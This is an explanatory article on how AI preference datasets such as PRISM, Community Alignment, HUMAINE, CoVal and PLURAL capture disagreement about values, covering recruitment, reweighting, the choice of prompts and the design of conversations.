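# Measuring the diversity of human values and contested opinions in AI preference datasets

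## How preference data is collected and what diversity means in it

A preference dataset records which answers people preferred when shown several answers to the same language model prompt. AI developers use these datasets to train models, and researchers also use them to study how much people agree about what makes a good answer. People disagree on many subjects. For example, one user who asks whether abortion is wrong may want a survey of the arguments, while another may want an answer that starts from her religion. Most early datasets could not show this kind of disagreement because of how their makers collected and released them. Since 2024, several teams have built datasets intended to show it.

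### From a choice to a trained model

Collection begins with a prompt, the message a person types to the model. One or more models then produce a candidate set, usually two to four answers. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a study participant, reads the answers and picks one, ranks them or rates each.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference data. Workers asked a model for help with a task or talked to it about any topic they liked. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a second version, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer.

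The developer uses the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer that no annotator has judged. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Even where annotators rank several answers, developers often reduce the rankings to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes, because pairs are easy to train on.

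The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *s* and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1 and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference. Equal scores give 50%.

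These predictions can be quite good. Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices and found that they matched closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, while a model also trained on harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. They say the predictions carry over to users if the crowdworkers represent those users well.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a hundred people choose between two answers to the question about abortion. Answer A lays out both sides and answer B defends one of them, and 60 people pick A. The scores that fit this result differ by ln(60/40), about 0.41. Anyone who knows this gap can work out the 60/40 split, but not why people split that way.

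When 60 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B, the split can arise in different ways. Sixty people may firmly prefer A and forty may just as firmly prefer B, with each choosing the same way every time. Or all hundred may find the answers about equally good, and each would pick A six times in ten. The split may also combine two countries with fifty people each, where 45 chose A in one and only 15 did in the other. Scoring these countries separately would give gaps between A and B of +2.2 and −0.85, so A would rank higher in the first country and B in the second. Pooling their choices gives a gap of 0.41, the same as in the other two cases.

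Reinforcement learning then makes this worse by pushing the model towards the answer with the higher score, which is A whoever is asking. An answer preferred by 60% of annotators can become the answer that nearly every user gets, including users who resemble the 40% who did not prefer it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists among the method's presumptions the belief that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences.

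Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, built by Bai and colleagues, does not help to separate these cases. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) count 169,352 comparisons in it from 115 annotators, all in English. Only one annotator judged each prompt, and the release does not identify who made which comparison. Researchers therefore cannot check whether two people disagreed about the same pair of answers, or whether one person's choices are consistent.

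The interface also let workers express how strongly they preferred an answer, but the release leaves this out. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so the data contain no ties. They also compared their own judgements with the workers' on about 320 examples and found agreement of about 63%, which they call poor; chance alone would produce 50%. The disagreements could come from different ideas of helpfulness, from careless reading, or from pairs with little to choose between them. The first is a serious possibility, because the researchers deliberately let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. They hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which was reasonable for training a generally useful assistant, but their approach leaves no way to study how the workers' views differed.

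### Four kinds of variation

Variation in preference data can lie between people, between groups, between topics, or within one person over time.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of variation between people. When a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people prefer a reply that affirms their faith, while others prefer a secular one about how healing takes time. Two neighbours of the same age and nationality could easily disagree about this. A dataset will record the disagreement only if people can choose between both kinds of reply, and by default models tend to write answers of one kind.

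Differences between groups are differences between averages, so they reveal little about any individual. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Plenty of older participants may still have liked Magistral best. Because participants chose their own topics, part of the gap may come from what younger and older people talk about.

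How much disagreement a preference dataset shows depends partly on the topics of its prompts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contrast "What is the capital of France?" with "Is abortion wrong?" Almost everyone wants the same answer to the first question, apart from style, but the same people may disagree sharply about the second. A dataset full of prompts about recipes and geography will therefore make people appear to agree, and a difference in disagreement between two datasets may be due only to their prompts.

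Finally, one person may judge the same pair of answers differently on two occasions. For example, an annotator might choose the balanced answer on abortion in March and the one that takes a side in April. She may have changed her mind, read more carefully the second time, or answered without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In a pooled dataset, her two choices look the same as a disagreement between two people.

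Each kind of variation requires different data. To compare groups, researchers need to know who the annotators are. To see disagreement about a single item, they need overlap, meaning that several annotators judge the same prompt and answers. To detect change within a person, they need to ask that person again.

### Stated and contextual preferences

People can also say what they want from a model before they see any answers. Kirk and colleagues collected these stated preferences in a survey and compared them with contextual preferences, which people show when they rate actual answers during a conversation. The researchers avoid the better-known term "revealed preference" because economists use it for a set of assumptions that justify inferring preferences from choices.

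In the survey, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed that a given quality matters in a model, and the software recorded a number from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, so most people wanted all three. Participants disagreed more about whether it matters that a model reflects their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

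After each conversation, the same participants rated how much these qualities had mattered in their choice of a favourite model. The ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers. The correlation could be weak even if people know what they want. Someone who cares a great deal about facts may choose by style when every model in the conversation gets the facts right. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation.

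RLHF uses contextual preferences, while Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles, can use stated ones. Stated preferences are cheaper to collect and easier to read, but an instruction such as "be balanced" doesn't specify which of two answers its author would call balanced.

### The five main datasets

Five datasets supply most of the evidence on how preferences differ. For PRISM, a team led from the University of Oxford surveyed people and then had them talk to several of 21 models, partly about their values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment, from Meta, covers five languages and gives annotators four answers at a time. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts. HUMAINE, from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, is mainly meant to rank models. Participants talk to two anonymous models at once and compare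 them on five criteria, including communication style and trust.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released data that OpenAI had gathered for its earlier study, *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants ranked four ready-made answers to a contested prompt. They also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to +10 and could add their own.

Unlike the other four, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, a large international survey with questions such as which qualities children should learn. Language models turned each respondent's answers into invented prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response that no respondent ever saw.

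| Dataset | Date | Makers | People | Countries | Languages | Judgements | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2024 | Kirk and colleagues, University of Oxford and partners | 1,500, of whom 1,396 held conversations | 38 of residence, 75 of birth | English | 68,371 rated answers in 27,172 exchanges | 3.4 on average |
| Community Alignment | 2025, revised 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, Meta | 3,603 | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi; 66% of comparisons not in English | 233,319 comparisons | 2 to 4 |
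| HUMAINE | 2026 | Petrova and colleagues, Prolific | 23,404 | 2 (US, UK) | English | 119,890, on five criteria | At least 3, median 6 |
| CoVal | 2026, collected for a 2025 study | Hitzig and colleagues, OpenAI | About 1,000 | 19 of residence | English, with reasons in any language | 18,384 personal rankings of four answers | Almost always 1 |
| PLURAL | 2026 | Agarwal and colleagues, Cornell University | 2,000 survey respondents | 20 | English | About 500,000 model-written preference pairs | 1 |

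The datasets count judgements differently, so their totals can't be compared directly. HUMAINE counts five judgements for each comparison of two models, so its 119,890 judgements come from about 24,000 comparisons. PRISM counts every rated answer. PLURAL has the largest total but the least direct evidence, because it consists of around 250 invented pairs for each survey respondent.

### What the data is for

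One use of preference data is personalisation, which means predicting what a particular user would like. This requires many judgements from the same person. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 67 comparisons per annotator for Community Alignment and 19 for PRISM.

Another use is to set defaults, meaning how a model behaves unless the user asks for something different. OpenAI used its participants' rankings and reasons to propose changes to the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes and raises the possibility of several defaults for people with different values. A single default can't satisfy everyone when people disagree. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores have the same limitation, since any single aggregated score encodes a particular compromise when preferences are split.

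A third aim is to have models reflect the spread of opinion, which is the core of what researchers call pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that this aim covers several tasks. Asked whether a city should have more car-free streets, a model might set out every position people hold. It might argue from a perspective the user specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility. Or it might give each answer as often as the population does, for example 50% of the time for one position, 30% for another and 20% for a third.

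A model can match the population in this last sense and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes and in the other 20%, so the population as a whole is evenly split. A model that reverses the groups, with 20% for the first and 80% for the second, still matches the population perfectly. The error can be detected only if the data record which group each person belongs to and include enough people from both.

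## Who is asked, and whom they stand for

To compare groups, researchers need enough people from each, but early preference datasets came from very few people. Zhang and colleagues point out that 28 of the 115 workers made most of the comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Researchers building newer datasets recruited far more people and tried to control who took part. They targeted different populations, and some had trouble finding people who matched.

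### Recruiting to a target

Kirk and colleagues wanted PRISM to include both samples that resembled a national population and participants from many parts of the world. They recruited everyone through Prolific in November and December 2023 and paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. Prolific could match samples to simplified census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, but only for samples of at least 300 people in the UK or the US. The participants still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers corrected part of the difference afterwards.

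Outside those two countries, most Prolific workers live in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 country studies because a single study open to the whole world would have filled up with people from the countries with the most Prolific workers. They set quotas that gave each world region a similar number of participants, and they balanced men and women where they could. A country qualified for its own study if it had more than one eligible worker, so it could enter the dataset with only a few people.

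Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators for Community Alignment to match people who already use generative AI in each of five countries, rather than all adults. They gave a data-labelling company target proportions for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The company paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The first wave, in April and May 2025, missed the targets, so the researchers ran a second in September and October to recruit more people from underrepresented groups. Even after both waves, 69% of the Indian annotators were men and 74% were under 35.

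Zhang and colleagues then used an algorithm to select a balanced subset of annotators in each country, 2,215 of the 3,603 in total. Age, gender and ethnicity in these subsets fall within five percentage points of the targets, except that the share of over-55s in France and Italy is up to ten points off. Education was too hard to balance. In the American subset, 76% had at least a post-secondary degree and 9% had gone no further than secondary school. The researchers warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

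They also recorded political orientation but did not try to match it. In the balanced American subset, 33.7% of annotators described themselves as left-leaning and 14.5% as right-leaning. The rest were centrists, declined to answer or did not think of themselves in these terms. Left-leaning annotators outnumber right-leaning ones in all five countries, though only slightly in India. Some of this gap may reflect who uses generative AI, since those users may lean left. The gap still matters for research on contested opinions, because a sample can match a country on age, gender and ethnicity and still contain few conservatives.

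About a third of the people OpenAI recruited for the study behind CoVal lived in the US, and the rest lived in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, Kenya and Japan. They were originally from more than 50 countries. OpenAI reports a wide spread of ages, education levels and experience with AI, but no national quotas, and it acknowledges selection bias.

The number of people per prompt is a tighter limit. On average, about 17 participants rated the criteria for each CoVal prompt. If OpenAI assigned prompts at random, five or six of those 17 would be American, and most other countries would have one participant or none. So the data can show that people disagreed about a prompt, but not what Kenyans or Chileans as a group thought of it.

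Hitzig and colleagues ran a limited test of whether this crowd's standards carry over to other people. They recruited 297 new participants from 31 countries to rank new answers to some of the prompts, and scored each answer by the original crowd's criteria. When newcomers preferred one of two answers, they chose the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was similar for 685 returning members of the original crowd. The criteria therefore fitted the newcomers' views about as well as the original crowd's, but did not fit either group's views very well.

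HUMAINE covers only the US and the UK, but Petrova and colleagues controlled for politics there as well as for age and ethnicity. They defined three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK, for a total of 10 American and 12 British strata. They gathered between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each stratum. The strata overlap, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three of them and could take part once for each. Filling the strata roughly equally gives researchers enough data on small groups, such as supporters of the British Greens. It also makes the pool of participants unrepresentative of either country, which Petrova and colleagues correct for in the analysis.

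### Reweighting the answers

The correction is post-stratification, which means reweighting answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_g W_g \, p_g$$

where $W_g$ is group *g*'s share of the population and $p_g$ is the share of that group's panel members who gave a certain answer.

Suppose 1,000 panel members choose between answers A and B, and young people have joined the panel in far greater numbers than older ones:

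| Age | Share of population | People in panel | Weight per person | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 30% | 500 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 35–54 | 35% | 300 | 1.17 | 50% |
| 55 and over | 35% | 200 | 1.75 | 35% |

A simple count gives 570 votes for A, or 57%. The weighted estimate is 0.30 × 70 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.35 × 35, or about 51%. Most of A's lead came from the surplus of young people. Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because 200 older people now determine 35% of the result. By the usual approximation, the weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 833 people.

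Weighting can't supply the views of people missing from the panel. Suppose nobody over 75 joined, although they make up 10% of the population. With no answers from them to weight, an analyst can only assume that they think like the panel's over-55s, 35% of whom chose A. If only 10% of the over-75s would choose A, the true figure for the population is about 48%, so most people would prefer B even though the weighted estimate shows a narrow majority for A.

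Weighting also fails when panel members differ from the rest of their own group. The 200 older people in the example do paid tasks online, and others of their age may have different tastes. Suppose 60% of all over-55s would choose A, compared with 35% of those on the panel. The population figure is then 59.5%, and the raw count of 57% is closer to it than the weighted estimate of 51%, because weighting gave more influence to older panel members whose tastes were unusual for their age.

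Older participants in particular may not represent their age group. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed live help by video call, and their work often arrived late or incomplete. The older people who finish such a task may well be more comfortable with technology than most people their age.

HUMAINE uses a more elaborate version of the method. Petrova and colleagues estimate a general score θ for each language model, and then how far each group's view of the model departs from it. They call this departure *u*. The score for the population is

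$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_{\text{age}} w\,u + \sum_{\text{ethnicity}} w\,u + \sum_{\text{politics}} w\,u\right)$$

where *w* is each group's share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.

The formula handles each trait separately, so it treats an older Black Republican's view as the sum of an adjustment for being older, one for being Black and one for being a Republican. It misses any views specific to that combination of traits. Weighting every combination separately would avoid this, but it would take 36 groups in the US and 60 in the UK. HUMAINE has about 24,000 comparisons, an average of 250 per combination, which is less than one for each of the 378 possible pairs of its 28 language models. With so little data, adding up separate traits is a sensible compromise.

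Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political weights must be based on some other estimate. The researchers did not stratify by gender, education or income, but they suggest adding gender, education and socioeconomic status in future work.

### Who picks the model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much the choice of participants affects everyone else. In their experiment, a small group picks a language model and the whole population has to use it.

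The researchers formed the small groups in seven ways. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a representative national sample. The other three drew 100 people from only the men, only the white people, or only the people aged 45 and over in that sample. Each group picked the model that its members had rated highest on average. The researchers then measured how well this model suited the whole sample, people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45. They repeated the draws many times and ran the experiment for both the US and the UK.

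They measured welfare, meaning how well the model suits a population, in two ways. Mean rating is the average score people gave the model, from 1 to 100. Mean choice is how often people rated the model highest at the start of a conversation, when up to four models replied.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly. Groups of 100 American men also picked worse models for the American sample as a whole than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. For any target level of welfare, the mixed groups were at least as likely to pick a model that reached it, a pattern statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Letting only one demographic group choose tended to lower the welfare of people outside it.

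Less intuitively, groups of 100 white Americans appeared to serve the American sample as a whole better than representative groups of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of a population belongs to a majority that rates model X at 75 and model Y at 70, while the minority rates X at 60 and Y at 75. The population's average is 72 for X and 71 for Y. Because these averages are close, a representative group of 100 people will sometimes pick Y by chance. A group of 100 people from the majority will pick X more reliably, because their average ratings differ by five points. Picking X more often raises the population's average slightly, but members of the minority lose 15 points each time X replaces Y. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that leaving out the minority had improved the outcome.

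Even the American sample's best model by mean choice was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers. Kirk and colleagues add that this share could only fall if people chose among all 21 models at once, and conclude that developers should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone in a population.

The 45% figure doesn't show that people want different things, since people with the same tastes will also split when several models are about equally good. The experiment also treats PRISM's sample, a few hundred people in each country, as the whole population, so it is better evidence that leaving people out has an effect than of how large that effect would be among all Americans.

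### English readers and online workers

Kirk and colleagues required PRISM participants to be fluent in English, and about 99% of the dataset's text is in English, while only a third of the comparisons in Community Alignment are.

Community Alignment's annotators had to know English too. They read and judged answers in their own language, but the instructions were in English, and they had to explain their choices in English so that the company could check their work. OpenAI also required its participants to read English, although they could give their reasons in their native language. HUMAINE ran in English as well, so all four datasets largely exclude people who can't read English.

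This requirement excludes few people in the US and the UK but many in Brazil or Italy, where those who remain are probably better educated than average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it made people with less education harder to recruit. About half of their French annotators had at least begun a graduate degree, and fewer than 7% had stopped at secondary school or earlier. Comparing the US and France in this dataset therefore partly means comparing a broader group of Americans with a narrower, highly educated group of French people.

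Annotators in India worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. Zhang and colleagues class 26% of them as Dravidian, a category based on a language family that includes Tamil and Telugu. Many in this group probably judged answers in a second language.

All four datasets also depend on people who take part in online research or do paid work on the internet. Kirk and colleagues describe their participants as active internet users who chose this task for the pay. The task didn't work on phones, which ruled out anyone without a computer. By the end of 2023, 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. This is a bigger problem for claims about what humanity wants than for a developer that wants to satisfy its current users.

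PRISM and HUMAINE both recruited through Prolific, so a finding that appears in both could still be specific to Prolific's workers. Petrova and two colleagues wrote HUMAINE, and all three work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants. They argue that public leaderboards rely on unrepresentative volunteers and that carefully recruited samples reveal differences these leaderboards hide. This is plausible, and PRISM's experiment supports part of it, but the argument also favours their employer's product. One of the three, Andrew Gordon, had advised the PRISM team as a Prolific consultant. The HUMAINE team has released its data, so researchers with no stake in the company can repeat the analysis.

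### Countries and cultures

Researchers often use a person's country to stand for their culture, because every participant can name one and national statistics are available to weight the answers. This works badly when a region's sample is narrow. In PRISM, 94% of the participants in the Middle East group are from Israel, and all the North American participants from outside the US are Canadian. A result for "the Middle East" in this dataset therefore mostly describes Israelis who do paid online tasks in English.

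Countries are also not independent of one another. Kirk and colleagues mention Australia, the UK and Canada, which share history and migration. Agreement among participants from these three countries is weaker evidence of a worldwide preference than agreement among participants from three countries with little shared history.

Ethnic categories have similar problems. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in their own words, in 264 different ways, and the researchers combined these into a few groups large enough to analyse. Their "Other" group includes both Indigenous people and people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab. Zhang and colleagues had little or no official data on ethnicity for France, Italy and India, so they used substitutes. In Italy they separated foreign nationals from Italians. In France they separated immigrants from everyone else, so the French subset can match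 its target for "ethnicity" whether its immigrants come from Belgium or Senegal.

Adding countries may not be the best way to add diversity. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within each country along two dimensions of values, but little difference between countries. The survey used everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips. The countries might differ more on prompts about abortion or religion. Still, recruiting 500 more annotators who are less educated, older or more conservative in the countries already covered might capture more disagreement than recruiting 500 English-speaking graduates in a sixth country.

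### Answers written by AI

Every method of recruitment assumes that participants make the judgments themselves. But someone paid per task can save time by asking a chatbot to write their explanations or choose between the answers. This would especially distort measurements of diversity, because many participants could end up submitting responses generated by the same few models.

Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants not to use language models and warned that those who did would not be paid, but used no technical measures to prevent this. One researcher read 100 randomly chosen texts by participants and judged that people had written all of them. The team also ran a commercial detector on the 46 texts of more than 50 words, and it rated 35 of them as 1% or less likely to be AI-written. A second researcher read the other 11 and also found no AI-written text. The detector rated one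 comment, a complaint that a dinner suggestion ignored other food cultures, as 88% likely to be AI-written, though the readers were confident that a person had written it.

Finding no AI-written texts in a sample of 100 is fairly reassuring, but it can't rule out a low rate. If a model wrote 3% of all the texts, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The check also relies on readers being able to recognise AI writing, which was easier in 2023 than it is now.

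By 2025, Zhang and colleagues had removed annotators from Community Alignment whom they suspected of using AI tools to write their explanations, along with others who repeatedly pasted in the same feedback. They removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks, but this total covers every kind of failure, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of AI use.

Most quality checks look for carelessness, not for annotators who use a chatbot to respond. In Community Alignment's attention tests, only one answer was relevant to the prompt. For example, an annotator might see a request for a school science essay, followed by one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. A distracted person may fail this test, but a language model would pass it easily. HUMAINE used a model to detect one-word messages, repeated text and signs of disengagement, and removed participants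 after three warnings. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed. Fluent messages from a chatbot would be unlikely to trigger a warning.

AI use is harder to detect in annotators' choices than in their written explanations, because a click on answer B looks the same whether a person or a program made it. Only 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons come with a written explanation, so the rest have no text from the annotator that could show whether a person judged the answers.

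## What people talk about and how a conversation with several models runs

Some prompts provoke more disagreement than others, so the makers of a preference dataset have to decide carefully who writes them. They also have to decide what happens after the first answer, because most chatbot users continue the conversation. Both decisions affect whether an analyst can tell where a disagreement came from.

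### Who writes the opening prompt

PRISM's participants wrote all their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. In the unguided conversations, participants could talk about anything. In the values conversations, they were to raise something important to them, perhaps to do with work, religion, family, politics or culture. In the controversy conversations, the topic was to be "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country".

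Some participants lost count, misunderstood the instructions or had technical problems, so the full dataset has unequal numbers of each conversation type: 3,113 unguided, 2,460 about values and 2,438 about controversies. For analyses that need equal numbers, the researchers also released a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people.

The controversy instruction refers to the participant's own community, and people in different places argue about different things. Free prompts therefore show what participants consider contested where they live. The drawback is that few people ask exactly the same question, and even identical questions get different answers.

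In Community Alignment, annotators began with preset prompts, which allowed several people to respond to the same prompt, and then wrote their own, following PRISM's values instruction. Of the 90,256 conversations, 62,295 (69%) opened with a preset prompt. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's language models, generate 1,146 of the preset prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages.

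The researchers told Llama to avoid politics, misinformation, hate speech, human rights, civil rights, and mental and physical health. The preset prompts ask for help with writing, planning, general knowledge, recommendations and life advice, or ask the chatbot about itself. Llama added detail to first drafts that were too generic. In the researchers' example, a request for help with a company culture statement could become a request for help with a culture statement for a luxury hair salon chain.

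Zhang and colleagues chose everyday topics because these were the uses of chatbots that had divided people most in their five-country survey. As a result, the part of the dataset best suited to measuring disagreement mostly leaves out the subjects people are known to fight about. Annotators could raise religion or politics in their own prompts, but usually nobody else judged the same answers.

CoVal instead gives many people the same contested prompts. OpenAI's researchers started from principles in the company's Model Spec that could reasonably be considered subjective, such as presenting perspectives from across a spectrum of opinion, being empathetic, refusing requests neutrally and not writing erotica or gore. They then created prompts from imaginary users to which these principles would apply. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts, and 986 prompts remained after Hitzig and colleagues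 removed low-quality material. One imaginary user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. A third, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead, asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

This selection suited OpenAI, which wanted to know where people disagreed with its rules, but it is less suitable for estimating how much people disagree in general. CoVal probably has no prompt about an issue that divides Kenyans but is unrelated to the chosen principles. The share of CoVal prompts that provoke disagreement is also weak evidence about ordinary chatbot use, because the researchers looked for contested cases.

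Another weakness of preset prompts is that people judge answers to questions they might never ask. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey respondents might have applied different criteria to prompts of their own. For example, a student writing an essay on polygyny may want data, while someone given the same prompt in a paid task may mainly notice whether the answer sounds respectful.

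HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, and nobody steered them towards controversial ones. Petrova and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations. About 72% were requests for information and 11% for personal advice. Health was the most common of 41 subjects, at 13%, followed by sports, technology and cooking.

These topics limit what we can learn about values from the dataset. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which of two models did better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that these qualities are rarely relevant in open-ended conversations. If a participant declares a tie on ethics after six turns about football, that isn't evidence that she shares other participants' views of ethics.

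### What PRISM's participants asked about

To find out what people talked about, Kirk and colleagues used a model to turn each opening prompt into a list of 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran an algorithm that looks for dense groups. It put 70% of the prompts into 22 clusters and left the rest unassigned. GPT-4 Turbo then named the clusters from their typical words and prompts.

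The instructions strongly affected which topics people chose. Under the controversy instruction, people were more likely to discuss gender and LGBTQ+ identity, abortion, or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The values instruction led to more conversations about relationships, job searches and religion. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. Climate change was the only topic whose frequency did not differ significantly between the instructions.

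This is good evidence that a sentence of instruction can change what a preference dataset is about. It also means that a topic's frequency in PRISM doesn't measure how much people want to discuss it with a chatbot. Participants held their conversations in the first months of the war in Gaza, and a team using the same instructions in another year would probably have found different controversies.

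The researchers next tested whether a person's background predicts their choice of topic by fitting a linear regression for each of the 22 topics. Each regression estimates how much gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion each change the probability that a prompt belongs to the topic, holding the other traits and the instruction constant. For example, a coefficient of 0.03 for women would mean that women were three percentage points more likely than otherwise similar men to raise that topic.

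Eleven percent of the coefficients were statistically significant at the 99% level. If background made no difference, about 1% would be significant by chance, so background has some influence. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did. Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants did, and people born in the US asked about abortion more than people born in any other region.

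Background may still have mattered in the remaining 89%. Some groups in PRISM are small and some topics are rare, so a real difference could easily go undetected. The 11% figure also counts coefficients regardless of size, so it may include differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at small neighbourhoods of very similar prompts to see whether each came from a single demographic group. In 84% of them, the mix of groups was at least as varied as random sampling would produce. In one neighbourhood, seven religious and seven irreligious participants ask whether God exists. So people from different backgrounds raise the same questions, though they raise some at different rates.

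The researchers report that people's preferences still differed within these neighbourhoods. This is useful evidence, because the topic can't explain differences between people who asked about the same thing. But the participants didn't see the same answers. A believer and an atheist who both asked whether God exists may have rated replies from entirely different models, so their ratings could differ even if they had the same preferences.

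### How topics can look like tastes

If groups raise different topics, they may appear to have different preferences when they don't. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, preferring model X to model Y in 60% of conversations about politics and 40% of conversations about cooking. Older people talk about politics 70% of the time and cooking 30%, and younger people do the reverse. Model X then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of its comparisons among older people and 46% among younger people. An analyst who ignored the topics would report that the two age groups favour different models.

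Model rankings in PRISM changed with the topic, as in the first part of this example. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that models differ in how willing they are to discuss controversial subjects. Across all topics, participants gave lower ratings to answers that refused to engage and, to a lesser extent, to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Together with length and formatting, these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, so they are at best a small part of the explanation.

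Topics may also explain some differences between leaderboards. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare anonymous models, OpenAI's GPT models did much better there than in PRISM. Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring many coding problems and practical tasks. They are also different people with different reasons for taking part, and Kirk and colleagues can't say how much the topics, the people or their reasons each matter.

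To limit the problem, PRISM compares models on its balanced subset, in which the three kinds of conversation are equally common. This removes differences in how often groups held each kind of conversation, but not differences in what they discussed under the same instruction. HUMAINE's ranking method does not adjust for topic, so differences in topic could explain part of the differences it found between age groups, which were larger than those for ethnicity or politics. Other researchers could test this, because HUMAINE's released data includes information about what each conversation covered.

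### From the first answer to the last

Once the first prompt has been sent, the datasets follow different procedures:

| Dataset | Opening turn | Later turns | When people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Up to four models answer | Two answers from the model rated highest at the start | Every turn |
| HUMAINE | Two anonymous models answer | The same two models answer each new message | Once, at the end |
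| Community Alignment | One model supplies four answers | The same model supplies four new answers | Every turn |
| CoVal | Four ready-made answers | Almost always none | Once per prompt |

In PRISM, up to four models replied to a participant's opening prompt. The software left out any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds. The participant rated each answer, and the highest-rated model continued the conversation alone, with ties broken at random. From then on, the model gave two answers to each new message, which differed only because the software sampled each with some randomness. Participants had to continue for at least one more turn and were asked to vary the length of their conversations between 2 and 10 turns, but many stopped after the second.

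The opening turn is a good test of how people compare models. The average participant saw about 14 of the 21 models across all conversations, and about 924 people rated each model. In later turns, participants chose between two answers from the same model, so these turns don't compare models. PRISM has 27,172 turns in 8,011 conversations, so about 19,200 turns, or 71%, came after the opening. Kirk and colleagues found that two answers from the same model were more alike in style and content than answers from different models, and that people gave them closer scores.

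The later turns are useful for studying which wording people prefer, but poorly suited to studying disagreement about values, because both answers usually take the same approach. If a person wanted a religious answer and the winning model writes only secular ones, every later turn will offer her two secular answers.

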